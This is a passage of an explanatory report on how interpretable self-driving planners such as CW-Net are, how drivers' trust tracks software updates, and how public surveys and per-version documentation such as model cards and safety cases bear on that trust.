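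*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as a model's accuracy beyond the maximum achievable from the true concepts. If the true concepts could predict the original planner's choice in at most 80% of scenes, and a bottleneck model matched it in 92%, the leakage would be 12 percentage points. A result of zero would not prove that nothing had leaked, since a model could lose accuracy through wrong labels and regain some of it through hidden information. Better labels would not prove it either, because, as *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) points out, a network can predict concepts accurately without its scores forming an effective bottleneck.

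An auditor could look for leakage in CW-Net by rounding every concept score to 0 or 1 and running *R′* again. If many choices changed, they depended on the exact scores and not only on whether each concept was present. Some of that dependence could be legitimate, because a score of 0.55 may reflect real uncertainty about a distant object. The auditor could then check whether the score changed with something unrelated to the concept, such as the lorry. Correcting scores by hand can make a leaky model's decisions worse, because it removes information that the second stage relies on.

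The planner in these tests received an already processed scene instead of raw sensor data. CW-Net would therefore have shown no cyclist whether earlier software had failed to detect the cyclist or the planner had received the cyclist's position and ignored it. Engineers would repair these two faults in different places, but the published accounts are unclear about which one occurred. MIT News says that the model was not properly configured to detect the cyclist, while Tomov says that the car detected the cyclist properly but the planner did not base its decision on this.

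CW-Net has therefore not been shown to work on a network that drives directly from pixels, where *C* would have to find its concepts in features learned from images. *Towards Safer and Understandable Driver Intention Prediction* (2025) notes that models with fixed concepts need hand-written labels and have done poorly on inputs that change over time. A driver uses several small cues over a few seconds to recognise that a parked car is about to pull out, and a list of concepts for single moments may contain none of those cues.

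### Sparse feature maps and modular designs

A weaker approach is to train the network to have features that are easier to inspect, without forcing the decision through named concepts. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Mirzaie and Rosenhahn, 2025) does this by adding a term to the loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce. The term applies to feature maps, grids that record how strongly each feature responds in each part of the image.

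The method scales each map, takes the highest value that any map has in each cell, and adds up these values. Training rewards a larger total. For example, two maps might each have four cells whose values add up to 1. If both maps spread their response evenly, the highest value in every cell is 0.25 and the total is 1. The total is also 1 if both respond only in the same cell, but it rises to 2 if they each respond only in a different cell. Training therefore rewards features that each respond in a small area and do not duplicate one another.

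Mirzaie and Rosenhahn added this term to TCP, a research system that drives from a single front camera, and tested it in the CARLA simulator. To check whether the result was easier to interpret, they compared saliency maps with the positions of pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles and traffic lights. In one simulated town, the maps covered 30% of the area of these objects, up from 9%. However, only about 2% of the highlighted area lay on the objects, both before and after. This suggests that the highlighted area roughly tripled, which is odd for a method meant to produce localised features. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn say the network also draws on useful regions outside the labelled objects. That may be true, but a person looking at the map cannot tell which regions those are.

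Bellone, Sell and Soe, in *Glass-Box Automated Driving*, prefer to divide the system into modules that people can inspect separately. They propose readable rules for high-level decisions, such as changing lanes, and neural networks for perception, where rules work badly. They are sceptical of written explanations from language models, which in their view describe a situation without giving engineers anything to debug. They present no experiments and concede that a completely transparent system is probably impractical on real roads.

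Their proposal brings back the main weakness of modular systems, because a lane-change rule can use only what perception passes to it. CW-Net keeps more of the learned planner, since its encoder can respond to patterns that no engineer has described. But those patterns must pass through the concept scores, and this could reduce performance.

### Does readability cost performance?

In the preprint, Kenny and colleagues report driving scores with CW-Net within 1% of those without it. Tomov also gives a difference of less than 1% in comparisons with leading driving algorithms. The researchers trained *R′* to imitate the original planner, so similar average scores are expected if the training worked. The two planners could still make different mistakes, because an average can hide regressions, as it can after an update. The original planner was also experimental and had known gaps, and a stronger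 planner may rely on finer distinctions that are harder to express in concepts.

Other evidence is mixed. Motzkus and Bernhard's autoencoder lowered their planner's score by about 5% before they switched off the harmful features. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* reports that some models perform substantially worse if their last stage can use only the concepts and not the information that bypasses them.

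Mirzaie and Rosenhahn found an improvement instead. On one set of simulated routes, TCP's driving score rose from 53.1 to 61.9 out of 100. On the public CARLA leaderboard it rose from 58.6 to 70.7, and the share of each route completed rose from 83% to 96%. But the leaderboard baseline was their own reproduction of TCP. They note that TCP's designers had reported 69 and that another team's reproduction reached only 48. Compared with the designers' figure, the gain is less than two points. The new version also ran more stop signs on the first set of routes, 0.14 per kilometre instead of 0.09. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn attribute this to faster driving, which gave the car less time to react to markings painted on the road. Their method puts no readable step between features and decision, so its success is little evidence of how a true bottleneck would affect driving.

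The flooded lane from Tesla's demonstrations shows why that drawback may be hard to avoid. Suppose a planner's encoder responds to standing water but the list of concepts doesn't include it. If the bottleneck works as intended, *R′* cannot respond to the water, and the planner has lost an ability. If the wrapped planner still avoids the water, the information must have leaked through the score for another concept. Adding a "standing water" concept solves this case, but not other cases that nobody has anticipated.

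An average score almost equal to the original planner's is a good result for performance, but it leaves open whether the explanation is faithful. Either the concepts contain nearly everything the planner needs in the tested scenes, or some of their scores contain more information than their names describe. To find out which, researchers would have to report a leakage test alongside the driving score and include scenes that depend on something outside the list of concepts. On present evidence, an experimental planner can include a readable step with little loss in average driving score. Nobody has shown that this holds for the strongest commercial systems or in rare situations.

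### What an update would require

Researchers do not appear to have published a trial in which they updated a planner beneath CW-Net and measured the effects. The network's structure still determines most of the work that such an update would require, as the table shows.

| What changes | What engineers must retrain | What they must recheck |
|---|---|---|
| Perception software that supplies the scene | Possibly nothing | Concept precision and recall, then driving |
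| The planner's encoder *E* | *C* and *R′* | Concepts, leakage and driving |
| Only the planner's original reward layer | *R′*, so that it imitates the new choices | Agreement with the new planner, leakage and driving |
| The list of concepts | *C* and *R′* | New and old concepts, leakage and driving |

The encoder row is the most important, because an old concept classifier or decoder may misread a new version's features. Engineers can reuse the labelled scenes, which are expensive to produce, as long as they keep some out of training to test each new classifier. They should compare the results concept by concept.

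Repairing an explanation can also change how the car drives. Suppose engineers notice the false reports of stopped vehicles and retrain *C* to remove them. This would change only the display in the parallel variant, but in the full version *R′* would receive different scores and might choose different paths, including at places where the false reports had happened to keep the car at a safe distance. Engineers therefore have to check the full driving system for regressions after repairing the classifier, as they would after any other update.

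The people who relied on the explanations also need an update, because what the safety driver learned from CW-Net about cyclists may not be true of the next version.

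## Matching trust to what the system can do

The safety driver in the CW-Net tests used a display to correct their mental model, a working idea of what the car will do and why. Most drivers have no such display and build their mental models from experience. After a few months, a driver might conclude that the car is reliable on motorways but clumsy at roundabouts, and pay closer attention at roundabouts. If that belief matches how reliable the car is in each situation, the driver's trust is calibrated.

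### Trust, reliance and willingness to ride

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that this party will do something important, whether or not anyone can monitor or control it. It bases trustworthiness on three things: ability, benevolence (wanting to do right by the person who trusts) and integrity (keeping to acceptable principles). All three apply to a company or a regulator, but only ability applies to a car. Drivers can learn something about a car's ability by using it, but a smooth drive doesn't show them whether its maker would delay a profitable update over a safety problem, or whether a regulator would notice if the maker didn't.

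Lee and See (2004) adapted the idea to machines in *Trust in Automation*. They treat trust as an attitude, the expectation that an automated system will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person could lose something. Reliance is a behaviour, such as looking away from the road. Trust influences reliance but doesn't determine it, since a tired driver may rely on a car despite doubting it.

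Calibration, the match between trust and capability, differs from resolution, which is how finely trust follows differences in capability. Suppose a car needs the driver's help at 1 in 1,000 roundabouts and at 19 in 1,000 crossings with cyclists. If a driver meets both equally often and expects to help 10 times in 1,000 at each, their trust is well calibrated on average but has poor resolution. They watch too closely at roundabouts and not closely enough at crossings.

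The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in *A Question of Trust* (2002), her Reith Lectures for the BBC, that people do well to trust those who are trustworthy and no one else, so they need evidence that helps them tell the difference. She did not think more trust was a sensible aim in itself. By that standard, a campaign that made everyone trust every self-driving car would be a failure.

People's trust in a self-driving car, its maker and its regulator can change independently. According to YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal*, Americans' impression of Waymo declined in 2026 while more of them considered using it. Trust in the regulator may also make up for a lack of trust in the car. In a 2026 poll commissioned by Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, 81% of respondents were concerned about sharing the road with driverless cars, but 61% said that minimum government safety requirements would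 address their concerns. The group campaigns for such requirements, so it had an interest in the result. People would also need a reason to trust whoever enforced the requirements, and they would have less reason if the regulator kept its test results secret.

Trust, acceptance (approval of the technology on public roads) and willingness to ride are three different things. hi-tech.ua's *Robotaxis still not mainstream* describes an American survey of 2,081 people in March 2026, in which 42% said they would refuse to use robotaxis even if they were completely safe. Doubts about safety therefore can't fully explain their refusal. Some people like talking to a taxi driver, want help with luggage, or object to the loss of drivers' jobs.

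### Too much trust and too little

In March 2018, a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's driver assistance system, steered out of its lane in Mountain View, California, and hit a barrier, killing the driver. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that a game on his phone had probably distracted him and that he had relied too heavily on the system. This is over-trust, which means expecting more of a system than it can do. A system's name may encourage over-trust. Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars* reports that in a 2023 survey by the motoring association AAA, 22% of Americans expected systems with names like Autopilot or ProPILOT to drive the car without supervision.

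Under-trust is the opposite error. A commuter in Phoenix might drive to work because she believes Waymo's cars injure more people than human drivers do. By Waymo's figures, its cars have far fewer injury crashes there than the human benchmark, so driving is probably riskier for her. Under-trust is harder to observe than over-trust because it leads to trips not being taken, which nobody investigates.

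The same driver can trust the car too little and too much in one journey. Someone who grips the wheel at every roundabout, where the car rarely fails, may relax on the quiet street afterwards, where it fails often. Asking that driver a single question about how much they trust the car would not reveal either error.

### Watching the wrong places after an update

An update that halves a car's mistakes can still increase the number that drivers fail to correct. In a made-up example, the old version makes 90 mistakes at roundabouts and 10 near cyclists over 100,000 km. Its drivers have learned to watch roundabouts closely, so they correct 98% of mistakes there but only 70% elsewhere. The new version makes 10 mistakes at roundabouts and 40 near cyclists over the same distance. If drivers keep correcting mistakes at the same rates, the number left uncorrected rises from about 5 to about 12.

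| | Mistakes at roundabouts | Mistakes near cyclists | Total mistakes | Mistakes that drivers fail to correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version, drivers watch roundabouts | 90 | 10 | 100 | 4.8 |
| New version, drivers still watch roundabouts | 10 | 40 | 50 | 12.2 |
| New version, drivers watch cyclists instead | 10 | 40 | 50 | 3.8 |

The update makes the car better on average, and once drivers have adjusted, the car and driver together are also safer. Until then, uncorrected mistakes are two and a half times as frequent as before the update.

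Drivers could take a long time to adjust their trust. The new version makes one mistake near cyclists every 2,500 km, so someone who drives 1,000 km a month would wait two and a half months on average to encounter one. If the company sends out updates monthly, many drivers won't see the fault before the next version replaces it. They also can't rely on uneventful driving for reassurance. By the rule of three, a driver needs about 300 passes without a mistake to be 95% confident that the car fails on fewer than 1% of passes through a given type of crossing. At two crossings a day, that takes five months.

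### An experiment on updates

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, tested how people cope when an update changes which cases a system gets wrong. One of their examples of the problem is over-the-air updates to Tesla's Autopilot, but their experiment was an online game. Paid workers sorted 150 box-like objects into defective and not defective, with advice from an AI named Marvin. In each round, a worker could accept Marvin's answer, which earned 4 cents if right and cost 16 cents if wrong, or choose "compute", which always gave the right answer but earned nothing.

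The researchers assigned the true labels at random, so no player could become good at spotting defective boxes. The only thing players could learn was when Marvin failed. Its mistakes followed a pattern in features players could see. For example, it might be wrong about every blue square and right about everything else.

At round 75, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. For one group of players, Marvin's mistakes depended on the same features as before. A second group received a compatible update, which fixed some mistakes and added none. For instance, if Marvin had failed on all blue squares, it might now fail only on small ones. A third group received an incompatible update, which introduced mistakes on objects that Marvin had previously got right.

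The compatible update raised the teams' scores. With the incompatible update, teams did worse than they would have with no update, even though Marvin was more accurate, because players had to learn the new pattern. Performance dropped after the update and then levelled off again.

The payoffs explain why the drop can be so large. Before the update, a player who knows Marvin's pattern accepts 80 right answers per 100 rounds, chooses "compute" in the other 20 and earns 320 cents. In the worst case, all of the updated Marvin's 15 mistakes per 100 rounds fall on objects that the player had learned to trust. The player still accepts 80 answers, but 15 are now wrong, so the player earns 65 × 4 − 15 × 16 = 20 cents. In that case, a player with an accurate mental model of the old version earns less than one with no mental model, who would earn 85 × 4 − 15 × 16 = 100 cents by accepting every answer.

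A player who learns the new pattern can earn 340 cents per 100 rounds, slightly more than before. But only 75 rounds remain after the update. In the worst case, the player has to learn the pattern within about four rounds to end up better off than without the update.

Bansal and colleagues use a compatibility score to measure how well an update preserves what users have learned. The score is the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. In the earlier example of 10,000 simulated scenarios, 1.2% of the old version's passes became failures, so the score is 98.8%. The score is lower for cyclists at junctions. If the old version had passed 390 of those 400 scenarios, the 40 regressions would reduce the score to 89.7%.

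An update does more harm to a driver if it breaks scenarios that the driver trusted the car to handle. Bansal and colleagues call an update locally compatible with a person's mental model if the new version still gets right every case that the old version got right and the person trusted it to handle. A driver who never trusted the car near cyclists would lose little from the new failures there. A company can't know what each driver trusts the car to do, so it is more practical to use the score for all cases the old version got right.

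Ordinary retraining does not keep compatibility scores high. The researchers trained classifiers on 200 examples and then on 5,000, using data about prisoners, borrowers and hospital patients. Every classifier improved overall, but compatibility scores ranged from 40% to 76%. In the worst case, a retrained model that predicted hospital deaths made errors on 60% of the cases it had previously got right. Moving from 200 examples to 5,000 is a much bigger change than most driving updates, so a carmaker would probably see higher scores.

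The researchers then added a penalty for errors on cases that the old model had handled correctly, much like the one Yan and colleagues later used to reduce negative flips. A moderate penalty made updates more compatible and reduced accuracy only slightly, but a strong one reduced it noticeably. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) tailored the penalty to individual users. One variant improved the balance between compatibility and accuracy by 72% for one test user and worsened it by 21% for another. Carmakers are unlikely to adopt this, because they would have to test a separate network for each driver.

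Driving differs from the game in ways that could make the problem worse or milder. Players found out after every round whether Marvin had been right, but a driver who takes over early never learns what the car would have done. Players could also think before accepting, while a driver accepts by doing nothing. Choosing "compute" always worked, and taking the steering wheel doesn't. But a driver may see a mistake developing and correct it in time. The game shows that a more accurate system can make a team worse, but not how often that happens in cars.

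### Driving studies with failures and surprises

Some simulator experiments come closer to driving. In *The More You Know*, Kraus, Scholz and colleagues (2020) measured trust repeatedly during automated drives and made the system malfunction for some participants. Trust rose at first, fell after a malfunction and recovered as the car kept driving without errors. In their second experiment, participants who received clear information about the system beforehand showed no such fall.

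The recovery in trust is reassuring only if the fault was rare or somebody had repaired it. A few error-free kilometres are very weak evidence that a fault that appears once every 2,500 km is gone. Yet they seem to be enough to restore trust, which would benefit the maker more than the driver.

*The evolution of mental model, trust and acceptance of adaptive cruise control in relation to initial information* (Beggiato and Krems, 2013) reports an experiment on how the initial description of a system affects drivers' trust and acceptance. The 51 participants drove a simulator three times over six weeks, using a system that keeps a set distance from the car in front. One group read a correct description, another read one that left out the system's problems, and a third read one that included problems that never occurred. Trust and acceptance kept falling in the group that had not been told about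 the problems. Problems that participants knew about in advance reduced trust and acceptance much less. Participants tended to forget limitations that they had read about but never experienced.

Both findings are relevant to release notes. If an update makes the car worse near cyclists, telling drivers should damage their trust less than letting them discover it. The effect of a single notice on the day of the update will probably fade, though, unless the car repeats the notice when approaching a cyclist. Neither experiment changed the software between drives, so these predictions about how drivers would respond to an announced regression are inferences from the findings.

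### Explanations that inform and explanations that reassure

Atakishiyev and colleagues observe that researchers have studied explanations for end-to-end driving mainly as a way to increase public trust and transparency. But an explanation that raises trust equally in reliable and unreliable versions of a system does not help people tell them apart. For example, if drivers rate their trust in a reliable version at 6 out of 10 and in an unreliable one at 5, explanations that raise the ratings to 7 and 6 only reassure drivers, while explanations that move them to 7 and 3 improve calibration. An experiment can show this improvement only if it includes an unreliable system.

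In *Why did my car just do that?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2015) compared messages given to 64 participants in a driving simulator, using a car that could brake by itself. Some heard a "how" message about the action ("The car is braking"), some heard a "why" message about the reason ("Obstacle ahead"), and others heard both or neither. Those who heard only "how" drove poorly. Drivers preferred the "why" message, which also led to better driving. Hearing both produced the safest driving but also more negative feelings.

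So a company that chose messages by asking customers what they liked would not choose the safest ones. The result also depends on the message being true. The experimenters knew there was an obstacle ahead in the simulator, but a sentence generated in an end-to-end car may not give the real reason for the car's action.

In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) showed 232 participants simulated drives with explanations, some of which contained errors. The errors made people less comfortable relying on the car and less satisfied with the explanation, especially in dangerous situations. They also lowered people's ratings of how well the car drove, even though the driving was identical.

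People evidently judge the driving partly by the explanation that comes with it. That is reasonable if the same faulty perception produced both the explanation and the path. It is a mistake if a separate language model wrote the explanation, because a poor explanation is then no sign of poor driving. The same tendency could also make bad driving look better when the explanation is fluent, which is more worrying, though the experiment did not test this.

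In *What and When to Explain?*, Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2023) used mixed reality to show passengers on real roads what the vehicle had detected, what it was focusing on, or both. Some passengers saw this information all the time and others only when the traffic was risky. Showing what the vehicle had detected improved trust, perceived safety and awareness of the surroundings without increasing mental effort. Limiting the display to risky moments helped when passengers felt overwhelmed.

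Kenny and colleagues point out that a human driver played the part of the automated car in such studies. The display therefore could not show why an automated planner had chosen a path, and passengers' trust increased in response to good human driving accompanied by graphics. The study is better evidence about comfort and timing than about whether passengers' trust matches what an automated system can do.

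The CW-Net tests are more relevant to calibration because the explanations led people to doubt a mistaken belief about the car. The safety driver became more cautious around the cyclist and began switching on the self-driving mode at lower speeds. The explanation reduced reliance on the planner in a situation where less reliance was warranted. A company that judged explanations by how much they increased trust would have counted this as a failure.

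Across these experiments, an explanation helps people predict the car's behavior if it contains information that they couldn't see for themselves and that accurately describes the planner. Showing passengers a box around a pedestrian they can already see mostly reassures them. The box indicates that the car's perception is working, but not that the planner will use the information.

Overload depends partly on time. Atakishiyev and colleagues say a takeover usually takes a few seconds. At a normal speaking rate, a ten-word sentence takes about four seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 56 metres. "Obstacle ahead" takes about one second. A long explanation may suit a passenger or a driver who has parked, but a supervising driver needs a short one before the car acts.

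### What the public says

Public opinion surveys usually ask about driverless cars in general. Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (2026) asked how comfortable people would be riding in one. The market research company JD Power combines several questions about comfort with one about intention to buy, and gives its latest result in *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026). Marist Poll's *Majority of Americans Not Likely to Ride in Self-Driving Taxi* (2025) asked how likely people would be to try "a self-driving taxi service such as Waymo". A Gallup poll, described in James's *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest*, asked what kind of vehicle would be safest. AAA asks about trust and fear, and Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* gives its results for January 2025. In Britain, YouGov (2026) asked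 whether "fully driverless cars" should be allowed on the roads, and then whether people would be willing to ride in one.

| Survey | Date and sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | February 2026, 5,119 US adults | Comfort riding in a driverless car | 71% not too or not at all comfortable |
| JD Power | April 2026, 2,898 US vehicle owners | Comfort and intention to buy, index from 0 to 100 | 39, unchanged since 2024 |
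| Marist Poll | July 2025, 1,542 US adults | Likelihood of trying a self-driving taxi | 56% not very likely or not likely at all |
| Gallup, in James | October 2025, US adults | Safest kind of vehicle | 13% chose fully driverless |
| AAA, in Puma | January 2025, US drivers | Trust or fear of riding | 13% would trust it, about 60% afraid |
| YouGov | January 2026, 5,168 British adults | Whether to allow driverless cars | 62% against, 20% in favour |
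| YouGov | January 2026, same sample | Willingness to be a passenger | 68% unwilling, 23% willing |

(The two YouGov rows take the published percentages in the order in which the questions put the options.)

Most people in both countries are reluctant, however the question is worded. Britain may be unusual in Europe and beyond. In YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, Britons were the most wary of the eight nationalities, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars. A smaller YouGov poll in Britain in October 2025 found that 59% of 1,000 adults would not feel comfortable in a driverless taxi under any conditions. If price and convenience were equal, 85% would choose a taxi with a human driver.

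Knowing more about the technology has not made Americans more confident in it. JD Power found that 58% of consumers could correctly identify full automation in 2026, up from 43% in 2024, while its confidence index stayed at 39. Trust also varied with the stakes: 54% had high trust in a self-driving car to pick up food, but only 31% to transport children. This is some evidence that people adjust their trust to the consequences of a failure, though not that they know how likely a failure is.

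Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds* (2026) reports a survey by the car services company Cox Automotive in which 64% of those who had never used a robotaxi wanted it to be "significantly safer" than a human driver. But 27% of respondents thought a robotaxi might be too cautious and hesitant. An update that slowed the cars down might therefore make some people trust them more and others less willing to ride.

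### Riders and non-riders

People who have ridden in driverless cars view them much more positively than people who haven't. In the Pew survey, 40% of riders said they would be extremely or very comfortable riding in one, compared with 5% of non-riders. In October, JD Power (2024) reported confidence among 76% of robotaxi riders and 20% of people nationally who had never ridden in one.

A ride may create confidence, but confident people are also more likely to take one. By Pew's figures, about 5% of adults had ridden and 40% of those were highly comfortable, which makes 2% of all adults. Highly comfortable people made up about 7% of all adults, so roughly 30% of them had ridden, compared with about 3% of everyone else. If riding changed nobody's mind, comfortable people must have been about nine times as likely to try it. That ratio seems high, but a report in ITS Digest on an earlier JD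 Power study describes riders as "new-tech adopters", and most Americans would have to travel to find a robotaxi.

JD Power found a 56-point gap in confidence between riders and non-riders, but the gap fell to 42 points when riders were compared only with non-riders in cities with robotaxis, 34% of whom were confident. In the Cox survey, 83% of riders said their perception had improved after a ride. Riding probably changes minds, although people don't always remember accurately what they used to think. Researchers could test this by giving free rides to a random half of a group and asking everyone the same questions before and after.

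Living near the cars also seems to affect trust. InsideEVs reports that about 30% of parents in Waymo's service areas would let their children ride in robotaxis, compared with 12% in cities without Waymo. Waymo does not choose its cities at random, so some parents in its service areas may have been more open to the idea before the cars arrived.

Survey estimates of how many people ride in driverless cars range from 5% to 18%. Pew found 5% in February 2026. A research brief by Irfan Batur and Ram Pendyala of Arizona State University puts the share at roughly one in fourteen, based on a survey of 8,567 adults in February and March. Gallup had already found 10% in October 2025, and Scripps News' *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* gives 18% for the Cox survey. Sampling error can't explain the range, since Pew's margin is only 1.6 points, but wording may explain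 part of it. The Pew Research Center (2026) survey asked "Do you ever ride in a driverless car", and someone who had tried one once on holiday might well say no. Others may count a ride in a friend's Tesla, even though it has a driver. This makes it unclear who belongs in which group when riders are compared with non-riders.

Even a genuine change of mind after a ride may not be justified. Someone who takes 100 five-mile robotaxi trips travels 500 miles. At Waymo's overall rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, the chance of being in an injury crash on those trips is about 0.03%. If the cars were ten times as dangerous, it would be about 0.3%. Either way, almost every regular passenger would complete all 100 trips without an injury crash and come away impressed. Passengers can learn from riding whether the car brakes smoothly, stops in sensible places and copes with ordinary traffic,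 but they learn almost nothing about the risk of rare, serious harm.

### After a publicised crash

Five days before the crash in Mountain View, an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. In an AAA survey soon afterwards, 73% of drivers said they would be too afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle, up from 63% in late 2017 (Insurance Journal, *American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles*, 2018). AAA's engineering director, Greg Brannon, told Automotive Fleet that any incident involving such a vehicle was likely to shake consumers' trust. The figure was still 71% in AAA's next annual survey (Cars.com, *Who's Afraid of Self-Driving Cars?*).

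The timing makes it plausible that the crashes caused the rise, but fear has changed just as much at other times. It rose from 55% to 68% between AAA's 2022 and 2023 surveys, then fell to 66% in 2024 and 61% in 2025, according to F&I and Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025). The 2025 survey had a sample of 888 people and a margin of error of 4.4 points, according to Kelley Blue Book. If the 2024 sample was about the same size, the five-point fall from 2024 to 2025 could easily be chance, but the rises of 10 and 13 points are too large for that.

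After a crash, people can also come to fear systems that the crash reveals little about. The Tempe car was a prototype running one company's software, and the Mountain View car had a driver assistance system that was never meant to work unsupervised. Neither crash was much evidence about Waymo's cars. People who became afraid of every self-driving car were treating different systems and versions as the same. They were right to learn something from the crashes about how companies test and supervise such cars, but the surveys measured only fear.

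People can also make the opposite error and trust a system too much. If a company released a bad version that happened to avoid a newsworthy crash, surveys would not show the problem.

### Whether trust is deserved

O'Neill (2018) argues in *Linking Trust to Trustworthiness* that polls are of little use to someone who wants to place trust well, because they record people's general attitudes but not whether people have good grounds for them. In the Gallup poll, for example, the share of Americans who considered fully driverless vehicles the safest option fell from 18% in 2018 to 13% in 2025, a period in which Waymo built up most of its safety record. People may not have heard of the evidence, may not have believed a company's account of itself, or may have been thinking of a different company's cars, and the percentage doesn't show which.

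Average trust can also hide the fact that some people trust a system too little and others too much. AAA's 2023 survey found that 68% of drivers were afraid of self-driving vehicles and that 22% of Americans expected driver assistance to work without supervision. Advertising that reduced the fear might well lead more people to expect driver assistance to work unsupervised.

Surveys are still useful for other purposes. A city can use them to learn how many residents object to robotaxis, and it has to take those objections seriously even if they rest on mistaken beliefs about crashes. A company can use them to learn what customers want to know.

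To find out whether trust is deserved, researchers would have to ask people how they expect a particular version of the system to perform in a particular situation, then compare the answers with its actual performance. They could ask owners of a supervised car how many times they expect to have to take over in the next 1,000 roundabouts. If the typical answer is 5 and the car's logs record 12, those owners trust it too much at roundabouts. Researchers could ask the same owners again two weeks after an update and check the new logs to see how far expectations had changed with performance.

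## Documenting each version

To find out whether owners' expectations match a car's performance, researchers need to know which version each car was running and how that version did in tests. Release notes are not detailed enough for that, so anyone judging a changing system needs a fuller record of each version. The company should complete this record before release and never rewrite it. If engineers find a fault later, they can add a dated entry, so readers can still see what the company knew when it released the version.

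### What the record must contain

The table gives possible entries for version 42 of an invented robotaxi system. The entries in the middle column could all be true, but nobody could check them.

| Subject | Vague entry | Entry an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Version 42 | Checksums of the weights and supporting software; settings; the cars, sensors and computers that run it |
| Training data | Millions of kilometres of real driving | Number of clips by situation, place, weather and light; the rules that selected them; what engineers removed; who or what labelled them |
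| Intended conditions | City streets | Two named districts; speed limits up to 50 km/h; only lit streets after dark; no snow |
| Known failures | The system may make mistakes | Failed to yield to a cyclist in 3 of 4,000 simulated encounters, all at night on unlit streets |
| Test results | Over 99% passed | Tests and failures for each situation; the simulator's version; whether engineers used the same tests during development |
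| Changes since version 41 | Smoother in narrow streets | Scenarios fixed and scenarios broken, counted separately for each situation |
| Release decision | Approved by the safety team | Name and post of the person who decided; the date; the evidence they saw; any objections and the answers to them |

The size of a training set is of little use to a reader who doesn't know how the data was selected. Suppose version 42 learned from 40,000 clips of cyclists. If hard braking triggered the recordings, most of the clips show near misses, and few show ordinary encounters in which a driver simply hung back. If any visible bicycle triggered them, many may show parked bicycles.

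The release entry should name a person because an investigator may later need to ask what that person knew. It should also record any objections, such as an engineer's complaint that only 800 of the 4,000 encounters took place on unlit streets, and the reason for going ahead despite them.

### Model cards and datasheets

Developers of machine-learning systems already use two kinds of document that cover part of what documenting each version requires. Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). It is a short document that gives a model's version, intended uses, training and test data, and performance under different conditions. One example card, for a network that detects smiles in photographs, breaks down error rates by age and gender. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru and colleagues proposed a similar document for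 data, inspired by the sheets that come with electronic components. A datasheet explains why a dataset was created, what it contains, how it was collected and labelled, and who maintains it.

A carmaker could put most of the table's test results on a model card and most of its training data details on a datasheet. Breaking down results by condition is as useful for detecting cyclists at night as it is for detecting smiles. But a card for a driving system also needs closed-loop results, because a car's mistakes change what its cameras record afterwards, whereas a smile detector's mistake on one photograph doesn't affect the next. The card also has to cover the vehicle, since the same model weights might be safe in a car that can stop from 50 km/h in 12 metres and unsafe in a loaded van that needs 16.

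A model card describes one model and has no standard place to record regressions after an update. Fleet data grow every day, so a datasheet for the whole collection soon goes out of date. For each version, the company would have to freeze a list of the clips it used and write a datasheet for those clips.

Neither form requires anyone to argue that the results are good enough; that argument belongs in the safety case. A company can accurately report 3 failures in 4,000 encounters on a model card without explaining why a car with that record should be on the road.

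### A small safety case

A safety case consists of claims, arguments and supporting evidence (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). It may contain hundreds of claims, but one is enough to show how the parts fit together.

Suppose the company claims that version 41, in its intended conditions, fails to yield to a cyclist at a junction in at most 1 of every 1,000 encounters. Its main evidence is that version 41 yielded in all 4,000 simulated encounters, which by the rule of three puts the failure rate below 0.075% with 95% confidence. This evidence is good only if the simulator is realistic, so the company also claims, citing 200 paired tests, that the car behaves much the same in the simulator as on a track. It adds that a separate emergency braking system would prevent most collisions if the planner failed to yield, citing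 measured stopping distances and track tests with a dummy cyclist.

Critics can now object to something specific. A cyclists' group might accept the test results but consider 1 failure in 1,000 too many. An engineer might accept that limit but point out that all the simulated cyclists had lights, although many cyclists in the district ride without them. The engineer's objection would undermine the argument even though every test result is genuine.

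Several standards help companies build such arguments. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, centres on the safety case. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faults, such as a camera that stops working. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault, such as a network misreading a cyclist in low sun. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. In an end-to-end system, hazards without a fault are usually harder to rule out, because the network can drive badly even when all the hardware and code work as designed.

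### One update through the safety case

The company now retrains the network on recordings from narrow streets and calls the result version 42. The cameras, brakes and emergency braking system stay the same.

| Evidence for version 41 | Does it still stand for version 42? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping distances | Yes, after a check | The brakes are the same, but the car may now approach junctions faster |
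| Track tests of emergency braking | Partly | The system is the same, but the new planner may leave it less room to act |
| 4,000 simulated encounters | No, engineers must repeat them all | They tested the old weights |
| 200 paired track and simulator tests | Partly, engineers must repeat a sample | The new network may react to flaws in the simulated images that the old one ignored |
| Version 41's record on the road | Partly, with less weight | It applies only as far as comparisons show that the versions behave alike |

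Version 42 fails to yield in 3 of the 4,000 encounters. The observed rate of 0.075% is below the 0.1% limit, but the 95% upper bound is about 7.8 / 4,000, or 0.19%, so the evidence no longer supports the claim that the true failure rate is within the limit.

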